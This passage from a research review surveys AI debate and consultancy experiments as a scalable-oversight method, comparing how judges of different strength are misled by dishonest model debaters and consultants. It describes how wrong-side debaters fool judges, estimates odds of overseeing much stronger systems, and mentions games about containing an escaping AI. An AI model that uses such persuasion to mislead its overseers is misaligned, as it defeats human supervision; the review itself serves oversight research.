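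The consultants also had an advantage with the model judge that they lacked with people, because GPT-4-Turbo selected their most persuasive arguments and then acted as the judge. People find different arguments persuasive than the model does. In a further test with human judges, Khan and colleagues used two weaker debaters that model judges had rated far apart, and the human judges' results were almost the same with both.

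The human and model judges also differed in ways that have little to do with ability. Khan and colleagues chose 21 of 30 recruits as human judges because they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts well, and these judges then had weeks of practice. The model judges favoured longer arguments, were overconfident, and sometimes changed their verdict when the order of the two answers was swapped.

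The human baseline is also uncertain. The 60% figure for direct answering comes from 24 questions, while the human debates and consultancies used 47 different ones. With only 24 questions, the standard error could be as large as 10 points, so the exact match at 28 points is partly luck.

The comparison therefore can't establish that the gain over consultancy shrank because the judges were more capable. People may have gained less because they are better judges, because they are less deferential, or because the consultants had tuned their arguments to a different judge. Separating these explanations requires testing judges of the same kind at several levels of ability.

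### Stronger and weaker model judges

Khan and colleagues also compared model judges, giving identical transcripts on 400 questions to several models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. As the judges became more capable, debate closed more of the gap between judging without the story and judging with it, while consultancy closed less, so debate's advantage over consultancy grew. Among models, stronger judges therefore gained more from debate, the reverse of what the comparison between models and people suggests.

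The weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, had trouble following long debates. Its accuracy fell significantly when they went beyond two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's did not. At least for longer debates, this fits the idea of a judge floor, a minimum ability that a judge needs to benefit from debate.

GPT-4-Turbo's remaining mistakes after debate were also partly random. When Khan and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts on each debate, its error rate fell by about a fifth. Voting can correct mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, but not mistakes the judge makes every time. In consultancy, it slightly lowered accuracy.

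Still, GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest judge in this comparison, had also written the arguments and selected the best of them. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when a different model selected the arguments, so some of GPT-4-Turbo's advantage may come from judging arguments it had selected itself. A fairer test would select the arguments separately for each judge, or use a selector unrelated to any of them.

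### Evidence matters more than argument

Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates with only quotations, debates with only arguments, and ordinary debates with both. It did worst with arguments alone, because a debater on the wrong side could lie more easily. It did best with quotations alone, as adding arguments to them helped the wrong side more than the right one.

The human judges also relied on quotations. In a survey partway through the project, 81% of respondents said they decided mostly by the quotations. Poor quotations from the debater defending the correct answer contributed to 67% of the judges' wrong verdicts in debates. In consultancies, 74% of wrong verdicts involved a judge who failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

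In one failed debate, for example, the question was what a character called Paul is doing in Tangier. In the story, Paul tells the narrator that he is researching a source of meat, and the narrator then says that he himself is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. The dishonest debater quoted the line about tourists and attributed it to Paul. The honest debater said repeatedly that the narrator had spoken it, but never quoted the surrounding words that would have proved this. The judge could verify that the line was in the story but not who had said it, and chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence.

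Anyone who could read the source text could have settled that debate in a few seconds. The judge was limited by seeing only quotations, rather than by weak reasoning, so a stronger judge with the same quotations might not have done any better.

### A judge that is harder to fool

Arnesen and colleagues tested how much of debate's advantage over consultancy comes from the judge being gullible. Before any training, their GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time. The researchers then trained the judge on people's verdicts from the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. They wanted it to be calibrated, so that when it was 70% confident it would be right about 70% of the time.

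They then tested debaters and consultants built from a small model, Llama 3 8B, on 433 questions. Besides ordinary and double consultancy, they used ensembled consultancy, in which the judge hears a consultant for each answer separately and the experimenters average the two results.

| Procedure | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | One side's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's case, on separate occasions | 72% |
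| Double consultancy | Both cases together | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with replies | 77% |

Ensembling corrects for a judge who trusts consultants too much, because the excess trust applies to both answers and cancels out. Suppose the judge gives a consultant's answer a probability of 80% when it is right and 70% when it is wrong. In ordinary consultancy, this judge accepts both answers and scores 50%. A 70% probability for the wrong answer leaves 30% for the right one. Ensembling averages that 30% with the 80% to get 55%, so the judge picks the right answer.

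Debate leads assigned consultancy by nine points. Four of those points come from hearing a case for each side and three from reading the two cases together, which leaves two that could come from the chance to reply. Those two may instead come from training, since the debate model had trained against an opponent and the consultant had not. Arnesen and colleagues also ran single-round debates, where no reply was possible, and the judge did just as well as with two rounds.

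The judge benefited from seeing evidence for both answers, but there was little sign that it benefited from refutation, the part of debate that the original proposal relied on most. Either the debaters didn't refute each other well or the judge couldn't use their refutations. The models were small, though, and refutation might help more with better debaters.

Debate beat assigned consultancy by 9 points with this judge and removed 28% of consultancy's errors. With the more trusting model judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment, it led by 22 points and removed 48% of the errors. This fits the suspicion that gullibility inflated the earlier lead, but the debaters and debate lengths also differed, so we can't attribute the whole drop to calibration.

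Arnesen and colleagues found another sign that consultants exploit the particular judge they were trained to convince. They also tested debaters and consultants of varying skill with an untrained GPT-4o judge. Win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, so much of what consultants learned from convincing one judge failed to convince the other.

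These results don't show how debate's gain changes with the judge's capability, because the table covers only one judge. But they suggest one way the gain could shrink. If stronger judges are less inclined to believe a lone adviser, consultancy will improve and debate's lead over it will narrow, even if debate is just as informative. Debate's gain over direct answering would stay the same.

### Letting the judge check some facts

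An informal experiment in 2026 varied how much the judge could find out about the subject. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three invented continents, including their politics and history, and 106 questions about them. One question is whether a blockade strengthened or weakened a state's economy. Answering it requires combining several facts from the description, and the wrong answer is meant to be plausible.

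Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could both read the description, argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The judge couldn't read the description, but it could ask a separate model whether the description supported a claim made in the debate, contradicted it or didn't address it.

The experimenter ran three debates per question and had the judges decide all 318 with different numbers of checks. The table gives the percentage of debates in which the judge chose the wrong answer.

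| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | not run |

Both judges made more mistakes with checks than without them. With two checks, the 70B judge got about 30 of the 318 debates wrong, compared with about 6 when it had none. The smaller judge's error rate rose less in proportion.

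The experimenter read the debates that the judges got right without checks but wrong with them. In about 60% of the 70B judge's cases, the honest debater made a claim that was true or nearly true, and the checking model called it false. This is mostly a fault in the checker. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that an official body had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and mentioned no dispute, but the checker answered "no" instead of saying that the text didn't address it.

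The 8B judge made a different mistake in about 80% of its cases. It checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then took the confirmation as support for the whole argument. A better checker wouldn't prevent this. The 70B judge did it less often, which suggests that the mistake becomes less common as judges improve.

The 70B judge made no mistakes when it had 20 checks, but it decided only 39 debates that way. A judge with a 1.9% error rate would get 39 in a row right nearly half the time, so the result doesn't show that 20 checks are better than none, though it does suggest that they are better than two. The harm probably comes from knowing a few isolated facts, and it may go away once the judge knows most of the facts.

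The experiment measured accuracy after debate but not debate gain, because it had no condition with direct answering or consultancy. If both judges would have scored 50% alone, debate raised the larger judge's accuracy by 48 points and the smaller judge's by 31. Nobody checked that baseline, and it could be too low because some of the questions may be easy to guess from the wording of the answers.

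The 70B judge's 98% accuracy without any verified evidence is surprising. Khan and colleagues had warned that, without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is right. But in the sample exchange about the blockade, the dishonest debater invents little. It admits that iron production eventually overtook the old bronze production, and argues that the drawbacks outweighed this. The wrong answers came with suggested arguments, so the dishonest side had less need to make things up. The dispute was mostly about what the facts meant, and a debater that lied more might have done better.

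### What changes when the judge can read the text

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4-Turbo as judge scored 48% with neither the story nor a debate, 75.6% with a debate, and 92.5% with the story. Debate therefore partly made up for not having read the story. A judge with the story gets only 7.5% of answers wrong. If debate removed just over half of those errors, as it did for the judge without the story, accuracy would rise by about 4 points, compared with 28 for the judge without the story.

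Even 4 points is probably too high. Debate removed that share of errors from a judge who lacked the evidence, and most of what it supplied was evidence. A judge who can read the story already has the evidence, so the remaining errors come from overlooking something, reasoning badly or facing questions with no clear answer. Michael and colleagues' debaters rated about a tenth of their questions as arguable, which led to an estimate that the best possible score was about 92.5%. On similar questions, a judge who can read the story may have almost no room to improve.

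The 90-second judges in Parrish and colleagues' first experiment fall between these two situations. They could look at any part of the story but couldn't read it all. On the questions described above, excerpts and arguments together raised their accuracy by less than 4 points over the story alone, and excerpts without arguments raised it slightly more. The comparison with Khan and colleagues' 28 points is uneven because human and model judges differ, as do the debates, but the smaller gain is in the expected direction.

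A judge's access to the source text is separate from its ability. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports an experiment, without debate, in which three AI judges looked for errors in answers based on a source text, both with and without the source. The most capable judge without the source scored 0.119 lower on F1 than a mid-range judge with it. Without the source, the judges also flagged between 73% and 80% of the text of error-free answers as wrong. The errors contradicted the source but left the answers internally consistent, so reading the answers carefully would not reveal them. Although the three judges covered a fairly narrow range of ability, a better reasoner would still be unable to recover facts it had never seen.

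Hidden-text experiments can show large gains for strong judges without showing much about judges who are close to the debaters in skill. Giving the same judge the text removes most of what the debaters could add, without making the judge more capable. If debate then helped less, that would be because the judge could see the evidence, and it wouldn't show that debate stops working for capable judges.

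In practice, the relevant material may be too long for any judge to read in full. A debate that shows the judge 3.5% of a story saves a modest amount of reading, but selecting passages from thousands of documents in the same way could help much more, even when the judge is strong. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to questions that need that much evidence. When they hid nothing from the judge, debate mostly failed to help, and Kenton and colleagues also found that debate helped most clearly on reading tasks with a hidden text.

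## Experiments in which judges of different strength see the whole question

A judge that sees everything the debaters see can try to answer the question itself, so its ability should affect how much it gains from debate. Kenton and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks and about five million model calls. In three of the tasks, the judge can't see a text that the debaters can, so the study tests the same judges with and without hidden evidence.

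| Task | Subject | What only the debaters see |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Science-fiction stories | The story |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The article |
| GPQA, extractive version | Very hard biology, chemistry and physics | An expert's explanation of the right answer |
| GPQA | The same science questions | Nothing |
| MMLU | School and college subjects | Nothing |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | Nothing |
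| PrOntoQA | Logic puzzles | Nothing |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | Nothing |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | Nothing |

For most of the multiple-choice questions, the researchers kept the correct answer and one wrong answer picked at random. A random wrong answer is usually easier to rule out than the tempting ones in the story experiments, which favours a judge working alone. For each mathematics problem, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 32 short programs as answers, and the researchers kept one that computed the right result and one that didn't. Gemini 1.0 Pro was also one of the judges, so on these problems it had to spot the kind of mistake it makes itself.

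Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, who spoke simultaneously in each of three rounds. Each speech could be at most 150 words. The model wrote four versions of each speech, and another copy of it picked the most persuasive. The four judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model from Google), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Gemma 7B was the worst judge and Gemini 1.5 Pro the best, with the other two roughly level in between.

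### Results for each judge

On the tasks with nothing hidden, debate beat assigned consultancy. The comparison with direct answering was much less favourable.

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, hidden text | Debate against direct answering, visible text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
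| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if debate had no effect. Kenton and colleagues counted anything below 0.05 as significant. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only judge for MMMU because the others couldn't read images, and its results with debate and direct answering didn't differ significantly (*p* = 0.11).

They think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, which would put it below the judge floor. They consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because both were weaker than the debaters but not too weak to learn from a debate. They conclude that debate helped such judges only slightly or not at all.

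The difference between those two is weak evidence that debate helped one judge more than the other. If both changes were gains with similar margins of error, chance could easily produce *p*-values of 0.037 and 0.1 for two judges with the same true gain. GPT-3.5's gain is also the only significant one among four judges. If debate had no effect on any of them and the four tests were independent, at least one would still come out significant about 19% of the time.

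The experiment could also have missed a modest gain. The five text-only tasks with nothing hidden have 640 questions in total. If debate changed the judge's verdict on a fifth of those, the gain would have to be about 3.5 percentage points to be statistically significant. At the same rate, the gain on the 128 image questions would have to be nearly 8 points.

### Why the strongest judge did worse

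Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most capable judge, and it was judging copies of itself. Its loss could come from its high ability or from the lack of a gap between it and the debaters. This experiment can't separate the two because no judge had one without the other. Kenton and colleagues say that this pairing reveals little about supervising stronger models.

A ceiling effect can't explain this loss, though, because it can only shrink a gain to nothing. Nor can the judge's reliance on its own knowledge, because a judge that relied only on that would score the same with or without the arguments. Unless the longer prompt alone distracted this judge, the debates must have changed more of its answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

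In the simple model, debate can lower a judge's accuracy by misleading it on only a few of the answers it knows. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 84% of the text-only questions correctly on its own, which in the model means that it knew 68% of the answers and guessed the rest. If debate raised its accuracy on the guesses from 50% to 60%, losing one known answer in twenty would cancel the gain. If debate raised that accuracy to 80%, it would take one in seven. In the model, debate eventually lowers the accuracy of any very capable judge, but in the earlier example that happened at about 93% accuracy. A loss at 84% means that debate either helped less with guesses than in that example or made the judge abandon more known answers. If the debaters had no advantage over the judge, that would explain why debate helped less with guesses.

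The selection of speeches might also have lowered this judge's accuracy. A copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the most persuasive version of each speech, including those for the wrong answer, so this judge, unlike the others, heard arguments that another copy of the same model found convincing. But selection was probably not the main cause, because accuracy stayed much the same without that step.

When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged debates wrongly, the judge seems to have been more at fault than the debaters. Of the 24 transcripts that the researchers read, from the logic puzzles and TruthfulQA, only three failed because the honest side argued badly. On the logic puzzles, the losing debater's objections were often correct, which suggests that a model told to attack an answer can notice things that an identical model misses when it judges. Debate may therefore still help when the judge is as strong as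 the debaters.

Having a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5, judge debates between copies of itself could settle the question. If it also lost accuracy, the likelier cause would be the lack of a gap in ability between judge and debaters. Another test would be to have Gemini 1.5 Pro judge much stronger debaters.

### When the stronger model chooses its side

After a debate, every judge scored below 84% on the visible text-only questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was more accurate than the weaker judges. A weak judge would therefore have done better to accept Gemini 1.5 Pro's answer. That works only if the stronger model is honest and usually right, and debate is meant for cases where nobody can assume this.

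Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy, in which a stronger model argues alone for the answer it prefers, with open debate, in which an opponent attacks that answer. Judges did somewhat worse with open debate when the preferred answer was right, but much better when it was wrong, because a lone consultant convinced them of wrong answers nearly as easily as of right ones.

Whether that exchange raises overall accuracy depends on how often the stronger model is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges accept 95% of a consultant's right answers and reject 15% of its wrong ones. In open debate, they accept 88% of right answers and reject 45% of wrong ones, catching three times as many mistakes. If the stronger model is right 84% of the time, as it was here, the judge scores about 82% with consultancy and 81% with debate. If the stronger model is right 71% of the time, the judge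 scores about 72% with consultancy and 76% with debate.

On the questions with nothing hidden, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with open debate and open consultancy, while the weaker judges did worse with debate. Compared with open consultancy, debate therefore worked better for the strongest judge than for the weaker ones, but it made the strongest judge less accurate than answering directly. The weaker judges could get most answers right by agreeing with a consultant that was usually right, whereas in debate the opponent's arguments dissuaded them from correct answers.

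In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' announcement of the paper, Fabien Roger, who had proposed open consultancy, said he wasn't surprised that it does badly when the consultant is mistaken. He sees it as a way to find out what a model believes, not to catch its errors. The researchers defended scoring the judge's verdict rather than the consultant's answer, because a consultant would receive the verdict as feedback in training. Roger's comments also led them to look for bugs and correct their results.

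If the verdict is used as feedback, overall accuracy may be the wrong thing to maximise. A judge who approves nearly everything the stronger model prefers teaches it little about its mistakes, even if the judge scores highly. Open debate gives more informative feedback on those mistakes, but it also leads the judge to wrongly object to more good answers.

### Do judges disregard the arguments?

Kenton and colleagues also had judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, a technique called chain of thought. This often helps models solve problems, but here it either made no significant difference or reduced accuracy. They suspect that a weak judge that reasons for itself disregards the better reasoning in the debate.

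That is close to the own-knowledge explanation, except that these judges may have worked out a new, worse answer while reading. The accuracy figures fit both explanations. They also fit a simpler one, in which the judge considers the debate but makes mistakes in its reasoning, as happened on the logic puzzles. Telling these explanations apart would require reading the judges' reasoning to see which arguments it mentions.

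The researchers also suggest that the disappointing results as a whole may reflect how chat models are trained. Developers train these models largely on questions followed by answers, and choose between training methods by how well the models do on tests in the same format. Judging a debate is much less familiar to them. Direct answering may therefore have had an advantage that would disappear if the judges were trained to judge.

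Unfamiliarity with the debate format is a plausible explanation, but it should have hurt all four judges, and GPT-3.5 did better with debate while Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. The explanation would fit better if developers had tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, the newer model, more heavily for direct answering, but nobody tested this. Three of the judges also made good use of debates about a text they couldn't see, so they could evidently follow the format. However, a relevant quotation from the text may make the verdict easy even for a judge that is bad at comparing arguments.

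Showing judges six example debates with the correct verdicts brought no significant improvement in this experiment. When the text was hidden from the judge, Khan and colleagues found that a few examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by six points but lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's. These results count only slightly against the explanation that judges are merely unfamiliar with debates, because examples in a prompt are a weak substitute for training.

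Judges were about as accurate after one round of debate as after three, even though debaters who speak simultaneously can't answer each other in a single round. Arnesen and colleagues found the same in debates about texts hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues call the lack of improvement a mildly negative sign for debate, but suggest that trained debaters might use the extra rounds better.

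### Changing the debaters instead of the judge

In a smaller experiment with one-round debates, Kenton and colleagues kept Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge and used debaters ranging from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. They measured how persuasive each debater was by how often it won.

When the text was hidden from the judge, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. On questions with nothing hidden, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to the judge's dependence on the debaters for information it can't get elsewhere. The debaters ranged from much weaker than the judge to equally strong. If the judge had relied heavily on the arguments when nothing was hidden, much weaker debaters should have affected its accuracy more. The result is consistent with the judge mostly answering for itself and occasionally being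 talked out of a right answer.

The second judge, Gemini 1.0 Pro, did face a debater stronger than itself. Its results were broadly similar, except that Gemma 7B was relatively more persuasive to it. Across all tasks combined, stronger debaters slightly raised judges' accuracy, including this weaker judge's. The effect was smaller than in the story experiments, so it only weakly supports the hope that judges will do better as debaters improve.

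Every debater was more persuasive when it defended the right answer, and this advantage was particularly clear when no information was hidden from the judge. But the advantage didn't grow steadily with the debater's skill, whereas in Khan and colleagues' experiments it did. If a stronger debater improves equally at defending truths and falsehoods, its added skill doesn't help the judge.

A small replication in 2024 tested four judges and seven debaters only on mathematics problems. The researchers generated 100 wrong answers to GSM8K problems, each with a supporting proof, and ran single-round debates between each wrong answer and the right one. The judges were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Debate beat assigned consultancy only slightly and didn't consistently beat direct answering. More persuasive debaters again didn't make the judges more accurate.

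The replication also shows that persuasiveness is a poor measure of a debater's ability. GPT-4o was one of the strongest models in the group, but all four judges ranked it fifth or lower out of seven. Two of the judges, including GPT-4o itself, ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first. Judges also tended to favour debaters from their own model family. An experiment that measures the capability gap by persuasiveness could therefore mistake the weaker model for the stronger one. Every debate had only one round, so the replication provides little evidence about whether a stronger debater is better at exposing an opponent's error.

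Khan and colleagues had also tried debate without hiding a text from the judge. They distinguish debates in which the debaters are more capable than the judge from symmetric ones, in which all three are the same model with the same information. For symmetric debates, they compare the judge with the same model answering alone, either given examples or using chain of thought. This is a demanding baseline because the model can reason about the question without also having to weigh the debaters' arguments.

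According to Kenton and colleagues, these debates did no better than direct answering, and the published results cover only judges that were the same model as the debaters. The result resembles the one for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is from a different model family, and has the same limitation, since both test only whether a model can improve its own answers by arguing with itself. Kenton and colleagues also cite discouraging work on that question, in which debate on reasoning problems did no better than a majority vote among the same number of answers. None of this evidence shows what happens when a strong judge hears even stronger debaters.

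### Judging skill and general ability

Engels and colleagues tested a wider range of judges by treating debate as a game between a judge and the debaters. They gave each model two Elo ratings, one as a judge and one as a debater. Elo ratings come from chess and convert win rates into a scale on which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. They then compared both ratings with the model's general ability, as measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

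On TruthfulQA, models with higher general ability were better judges but not better debaters. The results were similar on QuALITY and PrOntoQA, while on BoolQ both judge and debater ratings stayed mostly flat. We would expect debater ratings to stay flat, since both sides have access to any extra skill. Engels and colleagues regard the improvement in judges as promising, because a model that specialises in oversight might remain effective against very persuasive debaters.

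However, these ratings measure how well a judge does after a debate, not how much the debate helps. If judges skipped the debate on TruthfulQA and answered from what they know, the more capable ones would still win more often, and the debaters' ratings would still be flat. The graph would therefore look the same even if debate gain were zero for every judge. The rise on QuALITY is better evidence that stronger judges make more use of debates, because the judges can't read the story there.

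They also used the fitted lines to estimate how well oversight works across large gaps in strength. In their scheme, called nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. With the best number of steps, they estimated that debate has a 51.7% chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 points stronger than the first overseer. The chance was 13.5% for the party game Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a hidden killer, and about 10% for each of two other games, one about finding backdoors in code and the other about containing an escaping AI.

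Debate leads, but if one step is enough, its 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking one of two answers at random. All the rates fall further for stronger systems.

In this fit, accuracy after debate depends mainly on the judge's capability rather than on the capability gap. The line for debaters is nearly flat, so making the judge 400 points weaker reduces its chance of winning far more than making the debaters 400 points stronger does. But the fit covers only the models tested, so it can't show whether much stronger debaters would learn to mislead judges in ways that these couldn't.

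### A pilot with non-programmers

Language models know something about almost everything, so it is hard to find one that can judge with the whole question in view but is much less skilled than the debaters. Researchers at New York University therefore recruited people who couldn't program. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which they saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was correct. These judges could question the models and search the web.

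Each pilot had five judges, ten debates and ten assigned consultancies. In the first, with GPT-4-Turbo and easy programs, the judges got eight debates and all ten consultancies right. In the second, with Claude 3 Opus and harder programs, they got eight debates and nine consultancies right.

The researchers dropped the project because the models couldn't argue well enough for wrong answers. One consultant had to argue that a function that counts sentences beginning with "I" would return 1 for the text "Hello world". Its appeal to the function's "abstract evaluative condition" didn't fool the judge. Claude 3 Opus refused any instruction that hinted at deception, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. On harder questions it made a better case for wrong answers, but the debater with the correct answer also made more mistakes.

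The researchers don't count this as evidence against debate, because consultancy was meant to show that the models could exploit the judges' ignorance, and it showed the opposite. With ten verdicts per procedure, the differences would mean little anyway. At least one judge also found the answer alone by working through a program step by step. A careful person can follow a few lines of code without knowing how to program, so the gap in skill was smaller than the researchers had intended.

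The same difficulty may affect the experiments with model judges. Kenton and colleagues warn that training for honesty may have handicapped their dishonest debaters. If so, their debates were easier to judge than debates between models that lie well, and most judges still did as well or better when they answered directly, without a debate.

### What has changed since these experiments

Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro are several generations out of date, as are GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and the Llama models in the mathematics replication. The newer models in Engels and colleagues' games, such as GPT-4o, are outdated too, so a judge considered strong in 2024 would now be weak.

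This matters most for the judge floor. Gemma 7B's failure shows that some judges were too weak for debates of this kind. It doesn't show how large or expensive a model has to be today, because small models have improved a great deal. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which used newer models, also reports a floor above which debate beats consultancy.

The chain-of-thought result may not hold for newer models either. Developers now train many models to reason at length before they answer, which the 2024 judges did only when prompted. These models may be better at checking an argument step by step, as the logic puzzles required. But if a judge's own reasoning displaces the debaters', more reasoning could make that worse.

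Repeating the experiment with current judges on the same questions wouldn't settle much, because these judges can solve nearly all grade-school mathematics problems unaided, and debate would have almost no errors to correct. A useful repetition needs questions that a strong judge often gets wrong and the debaters usually get right. The 2024 comparisons never met those conditions with a judge as capable as Gemini 1.5 Pro, and using newer models won't fix that unless the debaters are also more capable than the judge.

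## Experiments that compare the critic's skill with the judge's

Two studies from 2026 used newer models and let the judge see the whole question. The debaters wrote their own answers instead of defending assigned ones, and the experimenters checked each answer against tests or a known solution. In the first study, debate mostly hurt. In the second, debate produced large gains for some pairs of models and none for others. The experimenters tried to explain the difference by comparing how well the critic and the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones.

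### A mostly negative first result

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported experiments with two pairs of models. GPT-5-nano judged debates by GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates by Qwen3-8B. The tasks came from a cleaned-up version of BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming problems, and from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

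In one format, a single proposer wrote a solution and a critic responded to it. In the other, two proposers each wrote a solution and argued, and the judge could accept both, one or neither. Each format had a matching consultancy version without the exchange, and an answer-only version in which the judge saw the solutions but no arguments. The debaters either used their first attempt at each speech or chose the best of four attempts.

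In 16 comparisons with consultancy, debate did worse in 11, tied in four and did better in one. Judges who saw only the solutions did at least as well in nearly every condition, so the speeches added nothing measurable to the stronger model's answers.

The worst results came from programming tasks that both GPT-5-mini proposers had got wrong. The judge gave the right verdict 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy. In the two-proposer format, it endorsed 90% of wrong solutions after debate, 39% after consultancy and 30% when it saw only the solutions. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. Debate changed 21% of the verdicts the judge gave when it saw only the solutions, and 76% of those changes were for the worse. If the rest were improvements, debate lowered the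 judge's accuracy by about 11 points.

However, debate could help only a little on these tasks. Both GPT-5-mini solutions were right in 82% of the programming rounds, so both were wrong in at most 18%. A 51-point gap in the rounds where both were wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most about nine points. On ARC-AGI, both solutions were right in only 44% of rounds, and debate did relatively better.

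Debate's one win over consultancy came on ARC-AGI, with GPT-5-mini as the single proposer. Without a choice of speeches, judges scored 72.6% after debate and 78.0% after consultancy. Choosing the best of four speeches raised debate to 80.1% and lowered consultancy to 75.0%. Debate therefore won by five points partly because the consultant became more misleading, and its best score was only about two points above consultancy's best. On ARC-AGI, too, showing judges the solutions alone worked as well as the best of the other formats. The results on these harder puzzles give more reason to hope that better debaters would help, but they don't show that the arguments were already informative.

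### Faulty tests

In a May 2026 paper, Elasky and colleagues blamed the 90% figure on faulty tests and ambiguous task descriptions. An automated review of all 1,140 original BigCodeBench tasks found a problem in 646 of them. One task asked for a series covering every day in a range, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January, that is ten days, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote code that returned ten and the judge approved both programs, so the test marked both approvals as mistakes.

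Errors like this could make debate look harmful when it actually helps. If both solutions are valid and the debate explains why, the judge will approve them more often, and each approval will be scored as a mistake because the test is faulty. Elasky and colleagues point out that a critic can also exploit a faulty test by correctly predicting that valid code will fail it. But that would make the judge reject more solutions, so it can't explain why the judge approved so many.

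The February experiments had already used a partly repaired version of the tasks, and it is unclear how many faults remained. The researchers then stopped using BigCodeBench because of its poor answer quality. The 11% and 62% figures may therefore reflect an easily misled judge, bad tests or both.

### Five pairs of debater and judge

The May study used one proposer and a critic that was free to agree, unlike the opponent in Kenton and colleagues' open debate. The main baseline was open consultancy on the same proposed answer.

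Elasky and colleagues used 976 competition problems from CodeContests+ for programming and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI, for logic. In the table, one point of macro-F1 is 0.01, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Debate gain over open consultancy (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
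| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (−3.4 to 3.1) |

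The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt, and Elasky and colleagues consider this the safer estimate. Using that estimate, the gains on the three successful pairs range from about 7 to 16 points. On the other two pairs, the experiment could reliably detect only gains of at least three to five points, so it may have missed a smaller benefit.

Debate helped mainly by making judges approve fewer wrong answers. Compared with consultancy, approvals of wrong answers fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all verdicts for the first pair, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus. Rejections of correct answers hardly changed. If developers use the verdicts to train a model, approving a wrong answer is the more harmful mistake, because it rewards bad reasoning.

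A ceiling effect can't explain the two failures. After consultancy, the gpt-oss judge was wrong on 18.1% of problems and the larger Qwen judge on 19.5%, so they had about the same number of errors left to correct. Debate removed 38% of the Qwen judge's errors but only 7% of the gpt-oss judge's.

### The critic's advantage

Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. First, the critic must be better at classifying answers as right or wrong than the judge is without seeing any arguments. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

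The debaters' greater problem-solving skill doesn't guarantee the first condition, and neither does the fact that models usually find it easier to check an answer than to produce one. Every debater in the study was better at checking than at solving, including those in the two unsuccessful pairs. The results match the comparison between critic and judge, shown here as the percentage of answers each one misclassified.

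| Debater and judge | Judge sees answer only | Critic | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 21.7% | 10.7% | 19.5% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2% | 9.1% | 19.2% | 8.3% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 37.0% | 21.9% | 30.3% | 19.3% |
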